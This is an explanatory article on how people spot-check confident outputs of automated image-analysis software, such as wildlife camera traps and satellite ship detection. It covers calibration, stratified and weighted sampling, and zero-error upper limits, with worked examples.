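# Human spot-checking of automated image analysis

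## What a spot check is and why it is needed

In a spot check of automated image analysis, a person checks a sample of the results that software reached with high confidence and that nobody would otherwise look at. Ecologists use image-recognition software to sort wildlife photographs, factories use it to find surface defects, hospitals to read scans, and intelligence agencies to find ships and vehicles in satellite pictures. These fields have far more images than people can look at, so the software handles most of them alone, and people look mainly at those with low or middling confidence scores.

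### The path of one image

A camera trap takes a photograph when an animal's heat or movement sets it off. A program called a detector searches the photograph for animals and draws a box around anything it finds. A second program, a classifier, may then name the species. The output, such as a box labeled "deer", comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning greater confidence. The project's staff choose a threshold in advance, say 0.8. A "deer" output that scores 0.93 counts as confident and enters the database without anyone opening the photograph. One that scores 0.55 goes to a person, who confirms or corrects it.

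A pipeline can also accept "no animal" outputs automatically. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the general form, which has two thresholds. Scores above the upper one produce an automatic "yes", scores below the lower one produce an automatic "no", and everything between goes to a reviewer. The paper assumes that the scores are true probabilities and that reviewers never err. Each automatic "yes" with score p then adds 1 − p expected false reports, and each automatic "no" adds p expected misses, so all the remaining errors are in outputs that no person reviews. Under these assumptions, if a pipeline accepts 100,000 outputs at a score of 0.98, about 2,000 of them are wrong.

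Under the same model, reviewing an image with a score of 0.5 prevents half an error on average, while reviewing one with a score of 0.98 prevents a fiftieth of an error. A manager who wants the most corrections per hour will therefore send every reviewer to the middle of the range, so ordinary review never reaches those 2,000. A spot check yields few corrections per hour, but it provides evidence about the thousands of outputs outside the sample, including whether a score of 0.98 really means a 98% chance of being correct. Muric and Minton assume that it does, but in practice a person has to check.

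Spot checks are needed partly because an automated classifier can be wrong with high confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call such errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". In their example, a classifier is trained on pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. It can learn to tell the animals apart by colour alone, and will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A confidence threshold won't catch this mistake, because the reliance on colour produces both the wrong label and the high score. Real systems also make such errors. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a test on video in which hand-written rules, such as one against objects that flicker in and out of view, exposed errors at the 94th percentile of confidence.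 Monitoring that looks only for uncertain outputs would have missed them.

Referral sometimes catches every error. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of factory inspection, the system made two errors on 270 test images. Both had scores below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.90 sent them to a person, along with 235 correct outputs. Reviewing 88% of the images leaves very little automated, and the remaining 33 outputs are too few to show that confident errors do not occur. Lowering the threshold would save labour but would mean trusting more scores that nobody had checked.

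### False alarms, missed targets and prevalence

A system can be wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by reporting a target that is not there, such as a wave marked as a ship. It can also miss a target that is in the image, such as a ship under thin cloud in a picture with the output "no ship". Missed targets are harder to find later because, unlike false alarms, they leave no record that someone may open and correct. Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues (2026) note in *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* that ecologists often set low thresholds for this reason, since people can review false alarms but missed animals are hard to recover.

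Moving the threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife models, tuned a model's thresholds on 4,626 images and then applied them to images unlike those the model had been trained on. The model reported animals in fewer empty images, but the share of animals it found, averaged over species, fell from 0.866 to 0.813, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.888 to 0.889.

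How much either error matters depends on prevalence, the share of images that contain the target. In a recent project in Yellowstone National Park, 120 cameras took 2.3 million photographs in about two months, and 930 of them, about one in 2,500, showed grizzly bears, according to Cowboy State Daily's *From Bear Wrestling To Wildlife Monitoring, AI And Tech Evolution Fuels Research* (2026). A program that labeled every image "no grizzly" would be right 99.96% of the time and miss every bear. A program that found every bear but raised a false alarm on one in a thousand bearless photographs would report about 2,300 false bears, more than two for every real one. A single accuracy figure hides both failures, so Potlapally and colleagues report the share of real animals that their system wrongly dismissed as background separately from the share of all automatic decisions that were wrong.

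### The workload that created the need

About 70% of camera-trap images are empty, because things like moving branches trigger the cameras, and for years people opened every image. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, ran an animal detector over 4.8 million images from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game in under three days, using sixteen processors. The project's owner at the department estimated that setting aside every image without a confident detection removed about 80% of the images from manual review. The detector found animals in night pictures that reviewers would have missed unless they brightened the image. It also mistook branches and rocks for animals, and the team reduced these errors by deleting detections that stayed in the same place for many frames.

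Idaho later used the detector in its wolf count, as described in *Camera-Based Estimation of Statewide Wolf Abundance in Idaho* (Thompson, Hurley and colleagues, 2022). Staff looked only at images with a detection scored at 0.8 or more and presumed the rest were empty. An image with a possible wolf scored at 0.7 was therefore treated as empty without anyone looking at it, so a spot check should include such images. To check for missed animals, the department compared reviewers who used the detector with reviewers who did not, and the first group found more than 99% of the wolves, elk, deer, bears and moose that the second group found. This is reassuring for large animals, but it doesn't show how often smaller ones were missed. It also takes the unaided reviewers as the standard, although they too miss animals in dark pictures. The department was stricter with images above the threshold, and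 species experts looked at every one labelled wolf or coyote.

Pipelines now do more than remove empty frames. *Hierarchical Re-Classification* (2025) describes how SpeciesNet, Google's species classifier, combines its scores with a detector's, rules out species that do not live in the region, and falls back on a broader label, such as the genus or family, when it cannot determine the species. The system in that paper immediately accepts any SpeciesNet output scored 0.8 or above, then accepts other images that resemble the accepted ones. A high-scoring error at the first step could therefore lead to more errors at the second.

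Some projects have tried removing human review altogether. Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues, including researchers at Google, ran images from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala through SpeciesNet with no human review. They then compared the resulting maps of where species live, and why, with maps built from experts' labels. The two agreed in roughly 85 to 90% of cases, and the work took days instead of six months or more, according to Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026). The percentage measures agreement between conclusions rather than the accuracy of individual outputs. The statistical models behind the maps can tolerate many wrong labels because they draw on repeated observations, but a warden who must act on a single photograph of a jaguar needs that label to be right. Rare and easily confused species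 remained a problem. Human review is still often the last step before analysis, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), but the SpeciesNet study gives projects a reason to drop it. Whether to drop human review is also a question where software reads mammograms without a radiologist or issues intelligence products that no analyst has reviewed.

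### How a spot check differs from other checks

In a full review, a person looks at every image. This requires no sampling or statistics, but it is the process the software was meant to replace. Thornton's team, with undergraduate assistants and a graduate student to verify their work, needed six or seven months per project and sometimes a year. Reviewing only the doubtful cases takes much less time and improves the results for those images, but it cannot measure the error rate of the confident outputs because it never samples them.

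Accuracy testing before deployment does cover confident outputs, using images whose right answers are already known. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the United States government, lists in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models in this way. But the test images may not resemble the ones the system processes once deployed. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* that their detector for British mammals found 96.5% of the animals in its validation images and that 98.8% of its detections were right. Those images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images, and they leave performance at new sites to future work. They also note that an earlier model trained on American photographs fell to 81.8% accuracy on Canadian photographs of the same species.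 Models can learn to recognise the vegetation and lighting at a camera station instead of the animal. Cameras and landscapes also change after the test, and accuracy changes with them, which is known as drift. A spot check uses images that the system is handling now, from the places where it is in use. Nobody knows the right answers for these images beforehand, so a person has to supply them.

### Trust, reliance and Pierson's argument

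The people who use a system's results also need to know how far to depend on them. Trust is a person's belief about how far a system can be depended on, and reliance is what the person does with an output, either accepting or overriding it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour. An analyst who thinks a ship detector is usually right trusts it, and she relies on it when she forwards its output without opening the picture. If her deadline is in ten minutes, she may also forward the output of a detector she thinks is poor.

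Calibrated trust matches the system's real accuracy, both overall and for each kind of image. Suppose the detector is right 99% of the time on the open sea and 80% of the time in crowded harbours. The analyst's trust is calibrated if she expects roughly those figures. She overtrusts the detector in harbours if she expects 99% there too, and distrusts it at sea if one bad harbour picture leads her to expect 80% everywhere. Lee and See describe both mistakes outside image analysis. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

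Good results do not prove good judgement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. They point out that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well without ever having told right from wrong. When an output is above the threshold, the pipeline accepts it whatever anyone believes about it, so everyone is in that person's position. People who do check tend to check less carefully when the system is usually right, which is known as complacency.

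An organisation that lacks evidence about the reliability of its software's confident outputs may refuse to accept any of them without manual review. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, describes this among American intelligence agencies in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Analysts still scan images by hand, although Pierson considers the software mature and the volume of imagery is growing fast (NGA expects that its data could triple within five to ten years). She attributes this partly to culture, classified data and slow procurement, and partly to accountability. Analysts answer personally for judgements that may lead to military action, and they have little doctrine on how to use a confidence score or how a machine's errors carry through into a finished product. Without a framework that establishes "justified confidence" in a system, she writes, organisations "default to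 manual review", which she regards as risk management, not hostility to technology.

Pierson wants rapid, wider adoption of automated image analysis. She would make machine detection the default and require a justification for manual scanning, and she thinks recommendations should not start with governance. She also asks for explicit guidance on validation and auditing so that agencies can approve adoption. She bases her case on professional experience and public reporting, and gives no measured error rates for the systems she would field. She does not propose spot checks by name, but they are one of the few ways to gather the evidence she says is missing while a system is in use, and they are equally useful to someone sceptical of her proposals.

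### Three purposes

People run spot checks to estimate how often the confident outputs are wrong, to find faults that engineers can repair, or to give users grounds for trust. A design that suits one purpose may work poorly for another.

Suppose a wildlife agency has 100,000 confident outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and 600 of the errors come from a few snowbound cameras that produced 3,000 outputs between them. The agency has time to check 300. If it draws them at random from the whole set, it should find about three errors, which gives a rough but unbiased estimate of the true error rate of 1%. Two of the three might show snow, but that is too few to establish a pattern. If someone suspects the snow and draws all 300 from those cameras instead, the check should find about 60 errors, enough for an engineer to see what is going wrong. The 20% error rate in that sample applies only to the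 snowbound cameras and is twenty times the rate for the whole system.

Fault-finding favours the second approach because errors with a common cause tend to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues base their search method on this assumption. The method groups similar images, samples each group, and then checks more images from the groups where errors have turned up. It starts from a single kind of output, such as every image that the system confidently labelled "cat", so it can find images wrongly labelled "cat" but not cats that the system missed. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) warns that samples drawn to a standard experimental design can indicate how well a model performs but still miss its confident mistakes.

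Neither sample is enough for staff to judge how much to trust the outputs. A ranger who hears only that 1% of outputs are wrong will rely too much on the snowbound cameras, where one in five is wrong. Seeing only the 60 mistakes may lead a ranger to stop relying on the other cameras, where the error rate is about 0.4%. The agency needs a separate error rate for each kind of image that its staff treat differently, and the staff who rely on the outputs need to see those rates. Estimating them takes more checks than estimating a single overall rate.

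## Choosing which machine outputs to check

A team has to choose a confidence threshold before it can sample confident outputs. A higher threshold leaves fewer confident outputs, and whether these are much less likely to be wrong depends on how well the scores match the system's real accuracy.

### Score calibration

If scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. To test this, a team takes outputs whose correct answers it knows and sorts them into bins by score, such as 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 1. It then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated scores give points on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence, as when outputs that score about 0.95 are correct only 85% of the time.

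The expected calibration error reduces the plot to one number. For each bin b, it takes the gap between accuracy and average score, ignoring the sign, and weights it by the bin's share of the images:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in the bin and N the number in all bins. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (*Beyond accuracy*, 2023) trained five species classifiers on mainly French camera-trap images and tested them on images from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. On the Portuguese images, the best model had an error of 2.4 percentage points, while a lightweight model that could run inside a camera had an error of 34 points. Most of the models were overconfident. Because the measure averages over all scores, a model can have a low average error and still be badly overconfident above 0.95. Anyone planning a spot check should therefore look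 at the top bins separately.

Overconfidence comes partly from training, which usually pushes the score of the correct label towards 1 even after the model already has the label right. The model also scales its scores to add up to 1 across its labels. A model with no "marmot" label will still divide a total score of 1 among other animals when it processes a picture of a marmot, and one of them may get a high score. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that scored how likely images were to contain a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and a recalibration curve moved them towards the middle. The paper adds that such networks tend to be poorly calibrated on data unlike their training data.

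High scores on familiar images are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Fergus and colleagues ran their British mammal detector on the whole dataset they had built it from, which contained 48,165 labelled animals and objects. Average confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 for every class, and only 13 detections scored below 0.4. They warn that these figures measure how decisive the detector is, and that it can be "confidently wrong".

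Other models are underconfident. In *DeepForestVisionV2*, Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for African forest animals on videos from Uganda and found a calibration error of 0.17, mostly because the model was right more often than its scores implied. Only six predictions fell in the highest score bin, so a threshold of 0.95 borrowed from another project could send nearly every video to a person. The low scores may result from label smoothing, a training method that discourages scores very close to 1, and from averaging the scores across each video's frames. Dussert's team found that averaging scores over a burst of photographs made models underconfident, while averaging the raw values from which a model computes its scores gave much better calibration.

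A team can also recalibrate a trained model with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw values by a number T before converting them into scores. A T above 1 lowers the top scores. Dussert and colleagues cut the calibration error by 38% on average with a single T for all three test areas. They chose that T using labels from the same areas, so the gain at a new site could be smaller. Scaling doesn't change which label scores highest. If a model labels a white dog "cat" with a score of 0.98, it will still label the dog "cat" after scaling, perhaps with a score of 0.93.

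### One threshold for every class and site

A single threshold can be strict for one species and lax for another. *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis* (Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues, 2026) compared a British mammal model with human labels on 234 garden images: 177 of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and 8 of badgers.

| Species | Outputs that were right, threshold 0.65 | Outputs that were right, threshold 0.95 | Animals found, threshold 0.65 | Animals found, threshold 0.95 |
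|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 100% | 100% | 61% | 47% |
| Hedgehog | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12% |
| Badger | 33% | 86% | 75% | 75% |

For badgers, the higher threshold removed most of the false alarms and lost no animals, but these figures come from very few images. For foxes and hedgehogs, there were no false alarms to remove, and the higher threshold lost animals. The counts for the three species add up to all 234 images, so none of the images was empty and the study could not measure how often the model reports a fox in an empty garden. After the developers retrained the model with 2,341 more images, it found 30% of the hedgehogs at a threshold of 0.95, so a "no hedgehog" output is still weak evidence that no hedgehog was there.

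Automated labels are least accurate for rare species, partly because models are trained on few examples of them. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, found that training on unbalanced data raised accuracy for common species and lowered it for rare ones. Labelling errors can also change the results of the final analysis. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, ran two classifiers on 51,588 expert-labelled images from Doñana National Park in Spain, with a score threshold of about 0.25 for all species. They then estimated the probability that each species used a given place. For deer, the estimate was 0.98 with both the experts' and the classifiers' labels. For rabbits and hares, it was 0.24 with the experts' labels, and 0.55 and 0.76 with the two classifiers'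 labels. The study did not test whether a higher threshold for rabbits and hares would have removed this difference.

Accuracy also varies with place and light. The model that Magaldi's team tested was right on 89% of animal videos from the forest interior and 72% from riverbanks, although the riverbank test was small. In Doñana, "empty" outputs were much less reliable at night than by day. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports that calibration for sound recordings also differs so much between settings that a fixed threshold is doubtful. A team with enough labelled images can set a threshold for each class and setting. Otherwise, it can keep one threshold but sample the classes and settings separately, so that a good average does not hide a weak group.

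### When a project discards doubtful images

Some ecological projects discard images below the threshold instead of sending them to a person. The remaining labels may be accurate but unrepresentative. Chemery, Edelhoff and Bothmann (2026), in *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models*, studied red deer in a Bavarian forest and kept only detections with a score of at least 0.96, about 17% of the total. Juveniles made up 13.0% of all the labelled deer but 8.0% of those kept. They attribute most of the change in the mix to the loss of poor images and call the two distributions approximately equivalent, but the difference for juveniles is considerable. The full set had about 18 juveniles for every 100 adults, and the high-scoring set had about 10. A manager who set a hunting quota from the second figure would greatly underestimate how many young the herd was raising.

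In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) used a program to score the body condition of deer in North Carolina from 1 to 5. A confidence threshold of 0.9 discarded 30% of the photo sequences. A simple statistical model of the remaining sequences showed no link between body condition and green, open habitat, but a fuller model of all the sequences did. The models differed in other ways, so the discarded images may not explain the different results. In simulations, one common method detected a real effect in 74% of runs with a threshold of 0.75 and in 60% with a threshold of 0.99. Another method's detection rate fell only from 80% to 78%. Cohen's team says discarding sequences may bias results if low confidence is associated with what is being studied.

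A spot check of the accepted images would not reveal this problem, since every label in the sample could be right. A project that discards images should also sample the discarded ones, as a separate group.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every confident output has the same chance of selection. The team lists all of them, gives each a computer-generated random number, sorts the list by that number and checks the first 300. An analyst who picks "a few at random" by hand will tend to choose clear or striking pictures. A simple random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but may contain few or no images from a small group.

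Stratified sampling avoids that. The team divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The type of output should always be one of the divisions. Class, site, sensor and season are useful where the team expects accuracy to differ or where users will treat the results differently. Day and night would be sensible strata in Doñana. For the same number of checks, though, each extra division leaves fewer per stratum. Crossing five classes with ten sites and four seasons would create 200 strata.

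Photographs taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so checking ten from one burst provides little more evidence than checking one. Reviewers can instead sample whole sequences, or one image from each. The test set in *Standing on Open Shoulders* had only three images of muntjac and three of red squirrel, and each species' images came from a single sequence. When the team calculated margins of error by repeatedly redrawing whole sequences at random, each species was missing from more than a third of the redrawn sets.

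Targeted sampling means checking outputs where someone suspects errors. The reason may be a user's complaint, a new camera, a species reported outside its range, or two programs giving different results for the same image. This method finds more errors per hour, as with the wildlife agency's snowbound cameras in the earlier example, but those errors alone are not enough to calculate an overall error rate. If analysts pick suspicious images by eye, nobody can know how much more likely they were to pick a wrong output than a right one.

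Makers of land-cover maps long ago settled on random selection. Nobody can visit every piece of ground that software labels as forest, wetland or another class in a satellite image, so map-makers draw a probability sample, in which every location has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and compare the map with a better source at those locations. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) advises them to estimate the area of each class from the checked labels, report confidence intervals, examine errors in the checkers' own labels and document any departure from good practice. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates the work of space agencies, now has a protocol on the subject, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (edited by Tyukavina, Stehman and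 colleagues, 2025). *Strengthening Land Cover Validation* (Tsendbazar, Tyukavina and colleagues), a presentation of the protocol, describes an unvalidated map as an untested hypothesis.

The same discipline has also had to deal with data that were not randomly sampled. Stehman, Fonte and colleagues discuss geographic information from volunteers as a potentially cheap source of reference data. Volunteers often label places they know or can easily reach, much as users of an image-analysis system report the errors they happen to notice. These error reports are useful for targeting checks, but their number depends on how many people were looking.

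### Weighting unequal chances

A team can check suspicious images more heavily and still estimate the overall error rate if it knows each output's chance of selection. It counts each error as one divided by that chance. An error with a 1-in-20 chance of selection stands for 20 errors, because on average 19 others like it stayed outside the sample. In symbols:

estimated error rate = (1 / N) × Σ (e_i / π_i)

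The sum runs over the checked outputs. N is the number of outputs in the whole set, e_i is 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and π_i is the chance that output i is selected for checking. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose the wildlife agency draws 150 of the 3,000 outputs from its snowbound cameras and 150 of the 97,000 from its other cameras. Each snow output has a 1-in-20 chance of selection, and each of the others has a chance of about 1 in 647. The checkers find 30 errors among the snow outputs and one among the others. The raw error rate is 31 out of 300, or about 10%. Weighting each error by the number of outputs it represents gives an estimate of 30 × 20 + 1 × 647 = 1,247 errors, or 1.2% of the 100,000 outputs, which is close to the true 1%. If the checkers had missed the one error among the other outputs, the estimate would have dropped to 0.6%.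 The weights make the estimate right on average, but a few errors with large weights can change it a lot.

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If the list leaves out a camera whose files failed to upload, the estimate does not cover that camera. A team also cannot work out weights afterwards for images that an analyst picked by eye. The team can, however, check every image that meets a written rule, such as all "wolf" outputs from one county, and take a random sample of the rest. Each image that meets the rule then has a selection probability of 1 and counts once.

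### A random core with targeted checks

For most projects, the best plan is to check a random sample of outputs, stratified by type, and add targeted checks. The random sample provides the error rates and can expose faults that nobody suspected. Repeating it at intervals can also reveal drift. Targeted checks give engineers enough examples of a known weakness to repair it. The team should label each check as random or targeted when it draws the image, and calculate error rates from the random sample alone unless it knows the chance each image had of being selected by either method.

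There is a reasonable case against checking a random sample of images. Most random checks only confirm that the software was right, and they take up hours that could go to suspicious images. That is hard to justify for the sake of a statistic when an error means a missed tumour or a vessel in distress. An engineer who already knows that snow confuses the detector can start fixing it without an overall error rate. Simulations by Cohen and colleagues lend some support to this case. Adding human labels for a random 10 to 50% of images improved predictions only a little over the program's scores alone, although it did improve the estimates of uncertainty.

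In those simulations, however, the program's scores favoured the correct answer on average by design, so the human labels had no hidden fault to expose. A real project cannot assume that. Targeted checks depend on someone's idea of where the errors are, and if the checks find few errors, the team cannot tell whether the software is good or the idea was wrong. A team that only wants to repair known faults can do without the core, but the core is worth the effort once anyone quotes an accuracy figure or relies on unchecked outputs. It makes sense to set the core's size first, based on the precision users need, and to use the remaining hours for targeted checks.

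### An example with ships

Later sections return to this invented example. A coastguard uses software to search satellite images for ships. The software cuts the images into 100,000 small squares, called tiles, and gives each one an output of "ship" or "no ship". People review all 20,000 doubtful outputs, and the coastguard accepts the other 80,000, which are confident, without review. It draws a core random sample of 300 tiles from the confident "ship" group and another 300 from the confident "no ship" group.

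| Group | Tiles | Random checks | Chance of selection | Tiles each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20,000 | None, as people review every tile | – | – |
| Confident "ship" | 6,000 | 300 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| Confident "no ship" | 74,000 | 300 | About 1 in 247 | About 247 |

The coastguard samples confident tiles marked "ship" separately from those marked as having no ship, because every error in the first group is a false alarm and every error in the second is a missed ship. Checking only the "ship" tiles would not reveal any missed ships. A simple random sample of 600 from all 80,000 confident tiles would include both groups, but only about 45 of the checks would be of "ship" tiles.

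The difference in size also matters, because an error rate of 1% would mean 60 false alarms among the "ship" tiles and 740 missed targets among the "no ship" tiles. Map-makers face the same problem when they measure a small change, such as forest loss, within a large area that the map shows as stable. A tiny rate of omissions in the stable area can add up to more loss than the map shows. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* and describe the effect of classification errors on area estimates as marked.

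The coastguard splits its 600 checks equally between "ship" and "no ship" tiles because it wants a usable estimate of each group's error rate. It uses the false-alarm rate to estimate how many patrols it may send out for nothing, and the missed-target rate to judge how far it can rely on an apparently empty sea. If it only wanted the most precise estimate of the combined error rate, it would allocate checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its best guess at the group's error rate. With guesses of 5% for "ship" and 0.5% for "no ship", it would check about 120 "ship" tiles and 480 "no ship" tiles.

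The "no ship" sample shows what share of "no ship" tiles contain a ship, not what share of ships the software missed. To estimate the share missed, the coastguard multiplies the sample's error rate by the 74,000 "no ship" tiles, which gives the number of tiles with missed ships. It then divides that number by the total number of tiles with ships, including those among the 6,000 "ship" outputs and those that people found among the 20,000 doubtful tiles. If ships are rare, even a very low error rate among "no ship" outputs can mean that the software missed a large share of the ships.

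Targeted checks are additional to the 600. Good candidates are "no ship" tiles in busy harbours or under thin cloud, and "ship" tiles where the chart shows a rock or an oil platform. If the machine keeps making mistakes in harbours, the coastguard can make them a separate stratum in the next round, with a higher but known chance of selection, so that those checks also count towards the error rate.

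## How many outputs to check and what the result proves

In the ship example, the coastguard checks 300 of the 6,000 tiles that the software confidently labeled "ship" and 300 of the 74,000 that it confidently labeled "no ship". Suppose the analysts find six false alarms in the first sample and no missed ships in the second. The software could still be missing several hundred ships in the 74,000 "no ship" tiles.

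### When a sample contains no errors

If the software is wrong about a share p of its outputs, a randomly drawn output is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.5%, a sample of 300 comes out clean 22% of the time, so a clean sample does little to rule out that rate. With p at 2%, it comes out clean about once in 430 times. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives, called the 95% upper limit:

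upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30. They credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who called it the rule of three. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only risks above about 3%. With 300 clean checks, the coastguard can rule out miss rates above 0.99%.

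A team can also choose the limit L first, then calculate the number of clean checks it needs, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L), rounded up.

| Upper limit the team needs | Checks, if all are clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of a group hardly affects how many outputs need checking unless the group is small. A Nippon Foundation form for rechecking negative slides adjusts a sample of n from a group of N to n × N / (n + N). This reduces 300 checks to 188 for a camera with 500 outputs, but only to 299 for the 74,000 "no ship" tiles.

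### When a sample contains some errors

Six false alarms in 300 "ship" tiles give an estimated error rate of 2%. The exact binomial interval shows how far the true rate might be from that. Its lower end is the rate at which six or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would. In a spreadsheet, with k errors in n checks, the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k). The coastguard's interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Its 6,000 "ship" tiles therefore contain an estimated 120 false alarms, with a plausible range of about 44 to 258. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many checks.

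Many statistics programs leave 2.5% on each side of a 95% interval even when the check finds no errors, which raises the upper limit for 300 clean checks from 1.0% to 1.2%. The coastguard can use either limit, as long as it chooses before seeing the result and states which one it used.

### How many ships the software may be missing

At the upper limit of 0.99%, the 74,000 "no ship" tiles would contain about 735 missed ships, counting one ship per tile. The 6,000 "ship" tiles contain about 5,880 real ships, since about 120 are false alarms. In the worst case consistent with the sample, the software's confident outputs therefore miss 735 of 6,615 ships, or one in nine. If people found another 2,000 ships among the doubtful tiles, the share missed by the whole operation would fall to about one in twelve.

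To lower the limit to 0.1%, the coastguard would need to check about 3,000 "no ship" tiles and find no ships in them. At a minute per tile, that takes 50 hours instead of five. The worst case would then fall to 74 missed ships, or about one in 80 of the ships in the confident tiles.

The combined error rate hides all of this. With an estimated 120 false alarms and no estimated misses among 80,000 confident tiles, the rate is 0.15%, and the coastguard could describe the software as 99.85% accurate. As with the rare grizzly bears in Yellowstone, a duty officer can learn almost nothing from that figure about whether an apparently empty stretch of sea is empty. Even if the software had missed 735 ships, the rate would be only 1.07%.

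### Using an upper limit in later decisions

An upper limit is cautious, so it makes a poor forecast. If the coastguard planned its patrols as though 735 ships were missing, it might move boats away from places that needed them more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to worse predictions and decisions later. The paper favours a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (a statement of how plausible each error rate was before the check) and updates it with the results.

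The choice of prior matters a lot when a check finds no errors. After 300 clean checks, a prior that treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible gives an average of 245 missed ships. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives 123. The paper recommends using real knowledge instead, such as results from earlier rounds. That is sensible for a stable system, but a spot check is partly a test of whether the system has changed. A strong prior from last year could outweigh this year's evidence. The coastguard should at least publish the raw counts so that others can use a different prior.

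*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes another problem with adding up limits, which it calls compounding pessimism. Suppose the coastguard divides its "no ship" tiles into ten equal regions and makes 300 clean checks in each. Each region has an upper limit of about 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 735 missed ships. But if the software were that bad in all ten regions, the analysts would have had to be extraordinarily lucky to find no missed ships in any of them. Treating the 3,000 checks as one sample gives a limit of about 74 ships for the whole area. The regional limits are still the right ones for a decision about a single region.

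### Related images

The formulas above assume that each check is a separate piece of evidence, which near-identical frames from one burst are not. If a team checks whole bursts of m frames, and errors within a burst have a correlation of r, the number of independent checks to which n frames are equivalent is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five frames per burst and a correlation of 0.8, the number of frames is divided by 4.2, so 300 frames carry as much information as about 71 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit is about 4%, compared with the 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 independent frames. Checking one frame from each of 300 bursts takes the same number of checks, and the limit is 1% if all are clean.

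Checking frames in clusters makes the estimated error rate less precise. If a team draws 300 frames at random from a list of 100,000, few will come from the same burst, and the ordinary formulas work well for estimating the error rate on that list. But a sample from only four cameras is weak evidence about a fifth, however many frames it contains, because the background and lighting at each camera affect all its pictures. Satellite tiles have the same problem, because one bank of cloud can hide ships in dozens of tiles from a single pass.

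The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption here, and a project should estimate its own from bursts that people have checked in full. It can also count errors by sequence, which often works better because an ecologist usually wants to know whether the software recognised the visiting animal. Five wrong frames of the same fox then count as one mistake.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether to release a batch of outputs or send it back for full review. Factories have long handled this with acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks n items and passes the batch if no more than c are faulty. The team chooses n and c by considering the risks of passing a bad batch and rejecting a good one.

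Suppose the coastguard wants to reject a batch if 1% of its "no ship" tiles contain ships, but accept it if only 0.1% do. All three plans below would accept a 1% batch about 5% of the time.

| Checks | Missed ships allowed | Chance of passing the good batch |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

The plan that allows no misses requires the fewest checks, but it is not the strictest. It sends back one good batch in four for full review, and reviewing all 74,000 tiles takes far more work than checking another 329.

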